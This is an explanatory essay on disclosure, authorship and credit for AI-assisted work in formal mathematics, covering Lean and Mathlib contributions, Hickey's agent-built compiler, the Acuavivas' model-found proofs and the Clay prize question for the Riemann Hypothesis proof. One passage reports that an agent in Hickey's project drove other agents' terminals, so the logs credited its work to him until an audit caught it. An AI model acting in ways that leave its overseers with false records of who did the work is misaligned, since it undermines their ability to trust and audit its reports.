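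Andrew Peterson suggested a template that would add a question or checklist about AI to each new pull request. Software could reject requests with an empty checkbox, though Peterson doubted that this would be worth the work. This check would also confirm only that the contributor had ticked the box.

Chris Henson preferred to list AI systems as co-authors of individual commits. A contributor adds a line such as `Co-authored-by: Aristotle Harmonic`, followed by an email address, and GitHub displays the name with the change. Anthropic's Claude can add the line automatically, while contributors to Mathlib had added Aristotle's by hand. This ties the disclosure to particular lines of code and keeps it in the project's history. But the line is ordinary text that anyone can add or leave out, and it doesn't show whether the system wrote a whole proof or made a small correction.

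Alex Kontorovich used Claude to look up theorem names and forgotten syntax, then copied the relevant parts of its answers into his own file. He asked whether the resulting code was AI-generated or still his. A yes-or-no question about AI use would put his work in the same category as Eric Vergo's pull request, for which Claude Code wrote the proof.

Two contributors recorded more. Pietro Monticone distinguished the results he proved by hand, the statements he fixed after Aristotle disproved them, and the Aristotle proofs he shortened. This answers Kontorovich's question better than a label for the whole file, because it describes what each party did. Vergo published his entire session with Claude Code, including his prompts and the agent's tool use. Readers of such a log can see who proposed an idea. Vergo did not think projects could require logs, since many tools don't produce them.

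#### Asking experts to sign

VibeRegistry, which its creator announced in February 2026, puts more weight on human review. *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026) describes it as a registry of AI-assisted Lean libraries kept in outside repositories. Comparator and a similar tool, SafeVerify, check the proofs. Experts can then examine the formal statements and sign off that they match the literature.

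In February, when Bas Spitters suggested using language models for this review, GasStationManager replied that models had hallucinated much more easily in brief experiments on related questions. The Annals audits a few months later are stronger evidence that models can help. Even so, an expert's signature, unlike a model's verdict, gives readers a person outside the project who has agreed to answer for the comparison.

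Finding those experts is difficult. The registry had two entries at its launch, one of them GasStationManager's own library, and the launch thread does not mention anyone who had signed off on a statement. In *Updates*, GasStationManager (2026) writes as a non-mathematician, so the registry cannot rely on its creator for this work.

LeanFrontier requires each theorem submission to include exactly one file with a claim about its provenance, but it evaluates the code and the claim without regard to who or what produced them. This is reasonable if users want only valid proofs, but it does not help someone who needs to know whom to ask about a definition.

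#### The Hamilton paper's disclosure

Chow and colleagues briefly disclose their use of language models in section 11.4 of the Hamilton paper. They used language-model agents to search for existing declarations, break down proofs, attempt them in Lean, test statements for counterexamples, and suggest fixes and reorganisations. They also used language models to help draft and revise the paper, including its explanations of formal signatures. They checked this material against the code and the mathematics. They treat the disclosure as information about research practice that has no bearing on whether the proofs are valid.

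This is more informative than a co-author line because it separates the kinds of task and shows that models helped write the explanations readers will use to judge the formal statements. That gives readers a reason to compare the explanations with the code.

However, the disclosure does not name any models or link any task to a particular theorem. Chow and colleagues say the project's own record distinguishes code generation, search, review and help with prose, but section 11.4 gives only these categories. In their acknowledgements, they use the history of the source code to credit named contributors for individual parts of Mathlib, such as Heather Macbeth for formalising the spectral theorem. An outsider can therefore trace some work by people who never joined the project more precisely than the work of the project's own agents.

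### How complete are disclosures?

There are individual cases of people leaving out their AI use, but no good measurement of how much they leave out. In February 2026, Li announced an automated system for formalising quantum computation (Li 2026, *MerLean*). A reader who had skimmed its webpage and found no mention of the language model asked which one it used. Li replied about three hours later that the system used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and referred the reader to the paper for details. Another reader then asked whether anyone who knew both Lean and quantum computing had reviewed the work. Li's prompt reply to the first question makes the omission look more like an oversight than concealment, but readers still had to ask for two basic entries in the record, the model and the reviewer.

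Contributors may have a reason to understate their use of AI. Mathlib requires them to disclose it, but its guide is also critical of AI-written code. A contributor who expects a maintainer to judge such code more harshly might call a generated proof "AI-assisted" or not mention the tool at all. Researchers could test for this by comparing disclosures with session logs in projects that keep both.

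Honest people can also leave gaps in the record by writing it too late. In the Hamilton project, whose workflow changed along the way, the authoritative record of the proof is the repository rather than the conversation with a model. The repository can show which proof was kept, but if nobody saved the conversation, it may be impossible to establish who first proposed the idea behind that proof.

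## Authorship, credit and prizes

Gaps in the record cause the most trouble when people divide credit. Journals generally do not accept AI systems as authors, because an author has to answer for the work by explaining it, correcting mistakes and withdrawing it if necessary. A language model can draft a correction, but nobody can hold it to a promise to publish one. The journals' rule settles who is responsible for a paper but not who had the ideas, although readers tend to assume that the named author had them.

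### One author and many agents

Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, followed the rule in a project where agents wrote nearly all the code. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing a group of Claude agents for five weeks in July and August. They produced a verified compiler, the design of a small processor and more than 320,000 lines of formal mathematics in Lean. Hickey submitted the processor design to a shared manufacturing run. No person reviewed the proofs. Hickey is the sole author and takes full responsibility for the paper. Citing the journal's AI policy, he describes the agents as instruments that worked under his direction.

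In his contribution statement, Hickey reserves to himself "all statements of results, designs, and rulings", but this doesn't mean he types them. In his method, a person describes an objective in English, and an agent returns the formal specification with the code, the proof and some tests. Hickey decides what to claim and whether the specification expresses it. Chow and colleagues made the same distinction when they let agents propose definitions but answered for those definitions themselves.

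To help Hickey judge a specification he did not write, the agent also returns a certificate, a simpler statement that Lean has proved follows from the theorem. The certificate is never stronger than the theorem, so it cannot make the result look stronger than it is. But a weak enough certificate would follow from almost any theorem, so Hickey still has to decide whether it captures the part that matters.

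Hickey kept unusually detailed records of his own share. They list 20 meetings with recorded rulings, one veto of a design and nine checks of sources that only a person could consult. During the last five days or so, he was engaged for about 37 of 117 hours. He first counted 44 hours, but an audit found that one agent had been typing instructions into other agents' terminals and the logs had recorded its keystrokes as his. Session logs can therefore credit a person with an agent's work. Hickey also warns that the hours measure his presence, not his attention.

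In the acknowledgments, he writes that he created the work "in collaboration with Claude", and he credits the agents with proofs, designs, drafts and corrections. Calling the agents instruments makes it clear who answers for the paper, though "collaborators" is closer to how he describes the work. He also answers for claims to be first. On the last morning, the agents searched the literature and found that others had already published two results he had believed to be new formalisations, so he adjusted the paper's claims.

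### A paper with Claude as its author

*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, which Anthropic published on its website in August 2026, breaks the rule by naming Claude as its only author. The Riemann Hypothesis predicts that all of the function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The paper raises the proportion that mathematicians can guarantee from 5/12 to 2/3.

A note on the first page attributes the argument and its verification to Claude. According to the note, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge "take responsibility for its communication". Anthropic says a fourth member of staff, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on the Lean formalisation.

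This tells readers more about where the argument came from than Hickey's author line does, but it weakens the promise that normally comes with authorship, because responsibility for communicating a proof is narrower than responsibility for its correctness. The Lean formalisation makes an error in the main theorems unlikely, but if someone found one, it would be unclear whether Furman and Alpöge had committed to retracting the paper. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in presenting its product as a mathematician. The company could have put the same information in a contribution statement and named the people who answer for the paper as its authors.

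### Credit for ideas that a model supplied

The main objection to the rule is that it can give a person credit for a model's ideas. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) is a good test. Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on five open problems about Banach spaces, which are spaces of vectors or functions with a notion of length and no missing limits. The proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, and the Acuavivas checked them by reading, without a proof assistant.

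One result is that every infinite-dimensional space in which vectors can be multiplied by complex numbers contains an infinite sequence of vectors of length 1 whose distances from each other all exceed 1 by at least some fixed amount. This remains true even if one multiplies any of the vectors by a complex number of absolute value 1. Mathematicians already knew that the distances could all exceed 1, but the excess might have shrunk towards zero along the sequence. The model found two proofs. The Acuavivas verified and printed one, and put the other on their website with a warning that they had not checked it to the same standard.

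No mathematician suggested lemmas or steered the search on any of the five problems. For four of them, the Acuavivas describe the model's output as essentially correct. They corrected small errors and imprecise citations, and filled in steps described as immediate. The output for the fifth had the right structure and most of the technical content but was not a complete proof, so they reorganised it and worked out parts that were only indicated. The human contribution therefore varied between problems, and the paper's two-name byline cannot show this.

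#### Two replies

One reply to the objection is to describe contributions separately from the author line. The Acuavivas are the only authors, but they explain what the model produced for each problem and publish its original output. Readers can then accept that the Acuavivas are responsible for the proofs without assuming that they invented the proofs.

The other reply is that people deserve credit for choosing a problem, verifying the answer and explaining it. The Acuavivas count all of these as substantive mathematical work. By their argument, some of the credit should go to people who are not listed as authors. Tomasz Kania proposed two of the problems and Kevin Beanland another two. Beanland had worked for years on questions related to one of his, and in 2016 he asked about a special case of it on the website MathOverflow. The paper names both men as proposers and includes their accounts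 of why the questions matter.

These replies answer much of the objection, but not all of it. A contribution statement helps only those who read it, and people who count a candidate's papers may not. Checking proofs has also rarely earned authorship, since journals ask anonymous referees to do it and at most thank them. The Acuavivas have a stronger claim than a referee because they completed one proof, rewrote the others and publicly accepted responsibility for all five.

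#### The fear of losing a result

The Acuavivas worry that if mathematicians automatically discounted theorems found with AI, authors who disclosed using it would lose credit and those who concealed it would keep theirs, since undisclosed use is hard to detect. The temptation to conceal it would be greatest early in a career, when one or two results can decide a job or a fellowship.

They also write that researchers may keep their best questions away from AI because they fear "losing" the result professionally if the model supplies the decisive idea. The field would then use its strongest tools on its less promising problems. The Acuavivas offer no data on how often this happens, but it is a reasonable prediction of how ambitious people would respond to getting less credit for AI-assisted work.

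Their remedy is to require authors to disclose how they found a theorem, but to judge it only by its correctness, novelty, significance and exposition. This is sensible for journals, since a theorem is worth the same whoever proved it, but it works less well for hiring, where the committee wants to know what the candidate can do. If a model found the proof, the committee has good reason to give the candidate less credit for finding it. It can still reduce the incentive to hide AI use by giving definite credit for the work that the candidate discloses, such as recognising a good question or repairing a broken argument.

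The Acuavivas would benefit from the standard they propose. It is also demanding, since it requires authors to understand a result well enough to explain, defend and correct it. Hickey would answer for a formal proof he had not read if he had settled the statement and the kernel had accepted the proof. The two standards agree about most papers, but they would disagree about a formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that the person submitting it did not understand.

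### Sphere packing, Fermat and Riemann

Formalisation makes credit harder to assign, because one person may have proved a theorem years before others translate it into Lean. The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely identical spheres can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions and received a Fields Medal for this in 2022. Sidharth Hariharan and others set out to formalise her proof, and the company Math Inc. then used its agent Gauss to complete the work.

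According to Live Science's *AI just verified a proof*, an opinion article by the mathematician Kit Yates, people wrote the blueprint, shaped the overall structure and made sure that the right concepts were in place. Gauss then filled in the missing proofs within days, which the human contributors had expected to take months. The division of labour is clear, but the article's credits don't reflect it. Yates names Math Inc. and Gauss but doesn't say who wrote the blueprint. The headline also credits AI with verifying the proof, which the kernel did.

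#### Two formalisations of Fermat's Last Theorem

Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem began in December 2023, according to the Lean FRO's timeline. It follows a modern route to the proof that he developed with Richard Taylor. In late August 2026, Chow and colleagues described the project as still in progress. Anthropic announced its own formalisation the following month.

If Anthropic's agents used the definitions, plan or code from Buzzard's project, the people who wrote them deserve credit for part of the result. If the agents worked only from published papers and Mathlib, that credit belongs to the people who wrote those. A list of the agents' sources, with the exact versions of any reused code, would settle the question much better than an argument about who finished first, because dates alone don't show what the agents used.

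Finishing first also doesn't make the other project pointless, because a formaliser who wants to build on the proof may care more about well-designed definitions than about a completed theorem. Buzzard also contributed to the Anthropic formalisation by compiling it at the company's request, which makes him one of its checkers, a different role from author.

#### Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof

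The argument in Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is new. Hindustan Times summarises the four-page statement in which he describes his part and Claude's. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced the technique with a series of transformations and that Claude determined how many the proof needed.

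He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me". In a footnote, he says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense".

Torres reports that Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes compared Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Someone who chooses an approach and keeps redirecting a model for months has a better claim to the result than someone who enters a problem and waits.

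Alpöge's account is credible partly because it gives him less credit than he could have claimed. But he works for the company that makes Claude, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Anthropic floated on the stock market in the week of the announcement, so praise for Claude also benefited his employer. Session logs would be better evidence than his recollection. Alpöge also wrote that a machine-generated draft of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many reports repeated the figure, but it should be disregarded, because International Business Times says that he has since apologised for it as a joke.

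Alpöge could not yet sign a full paper on the proof under the Acuavivas' standard, because he cannot explain all of it. He could already answer for the theorem under Hickey's standard, since the formal statement is right and several kernels have accepted the proof. His conduct fits both standards, since he released the code with a short statement and says he intends to understand the argument before writing it up properly.

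| Project | Who set the direction | Who wrote the main statement | Who supplied the proof | Who received credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing in eight dimensions | The people who wrote the blueprint | Not specified | Viazovska the argument; people and Gauss the Lean code | Viazovska, Math Inc. and Gauss, in Live Science |
| Fermat, Buzzard's project | Buzzard, by a route developed with Taylor | Not specified | Earlier mathematicians the argument; the project is writing the Lean code | Buzzard, as leader |
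| Fermat, Anthropic's formalisation | Anthropic | Not specified | Earlier mathematicians the argument; Anthropic the Lean code | Anthropic |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge | Mathlib's contributors, before the proof existed | Alpöge and Claude | Alpöge and Claude, in Alpöge's statement |

Disputes about human authors can also involve their employers, although a co-author's employer has no bearing on what that person contributed. In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on the equations of fluid motion the same day OpenAI announced a related result. Hindustan Times reports that Buckmaster accused Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

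### Who should receive the Clay prize?

The Riemann Hypothesis carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, published in early December, quotes him on whether Alpöge will receive the prize: "The conversations are ongoing. We haven't decided."

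The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives the institute sole authority to award the prizes and to modify or interpret the rules. According to its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, nobody can submit a solution directly, and a proposed solution must meet three conditions before the institute will consider it. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, a Swedish news report, describes these as publication in a qualifying journal, at least two years of scrutiny after that, and wide acceptance among mathematicians. No journal had published a full account of the proof by early December 2026, so under these rules the institute could not award the prize before December 2028.

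The Swedish report adds that only people can receive the money, that several people can share it, and that the rules don't mention proofs made with AI. So Claude cannot win, and the institute has to decide whether Alpöge solved the problem in the sense the prize was meant to reward.

The case for him is that he chose the approach, found the substitute for Stepanov's technique, guided the work for months and published a proof that other people could check. The case against him is that Claude supplied the crucial steps, as he says himself. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be an achievement in helicopter technology and have nothing to do with mountaineering. On that view, most of the credit would belong to the people who built Claude. The comparison works better for a prize that rewards skill than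 for one that rewards a solution, because a mountaineer wants to make the climb, while mathematicians also wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true.

They also wanted to know why it is true. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters he was "super excited" to see the problem solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, adding that no person fully understands it yet. The journal requirement could help people understand the proof, because somebody will have to turn the Lean code into an article that referees can assess. If other mathematicians do most of that work, the institute will also have to consider whether explaining a proof counts as part of solving the problem.

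The only Millennium Prize awarded so far raised a question of credit, though no AI was involved. Grigori Perelman turned down the money for proving the Poincaré conjecture, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton had contributed as much as he had.

### What a proof owes to library authors

Most of the people whose code a large proof uses are missing from its author line. Alpöge's proof and the Hamilton project both depend heavily on Mathlib. In their acknowledgments, Chow and colleagues thank these contributors, among others:

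| Part of Mathlib | Main contributors | Use in the Hamilton proof |
|---|---|---|
| Manifolds and smooth maps | Sébastien Gouëzel, Floris van Doorn, Heather Macbeth, Yury Kudryashov and Patrick Massot | Every geometric object |
| Riemannian metrics, which define lengths and angles | Gouëzel | The project's own type of smooth metrics |
| Covariant derivatives, which compare vectors at nearby points | Massot, Michael Rothgang and Macbeth | The standard derivative on a curved space |
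| Solutions of ordinary differential equations | Winston Yin and Kudryashov | Turning a Ricci–DeTurck solution into a Ricci flow |

They also thank contributors who answered their questions, four people who worked on an earlier attempt to formalise Ricci flow, and Jack Lee, who shared the source files of his textbooks. They say the lists are necessarily incomplete.

Agents make such acknowledgments easier to forget. A formaliser who searches Mathlib by hand often learns who wrote the relevant file and may ask that person for advice, but an agent can find the same theorem and use it in a proof without anyone noticing. Lean can trace which declarations a proof depends on, so a program could help by collecting the "Authors" lines of the files that contain them.

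Such a list would be long, would give a minor lemma the same weight as the definition of a manifold, and would omit reviewers and people who gave advice. Chow and colleagues' acknowledgments are more useful because they explain what each contribution made possible. To write them, Chow and colleagues had to understand how their own proof works. For the Riemann proof, the same approach would give particular credit to David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, whose work on the zeta function let the checkers start from a statement that the community already trusted.

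United States copyright law protects only works with a human author, so parts of an agent-written proof may have no owner. An open-source licence lets people use code on conditions, such as keeping the author's name, that may be hard to enforce if nobody owns the code. A project would need to know which lines people wrote, but Hickey says his records cannot separate the Lean code that agents generated from the code that a person wrote. Human-written code keeps its owner and licence when an agent-written project copies it, so Chow and colleagues record the licence of the code they took from Scott Armstrong and Julia Kempe.
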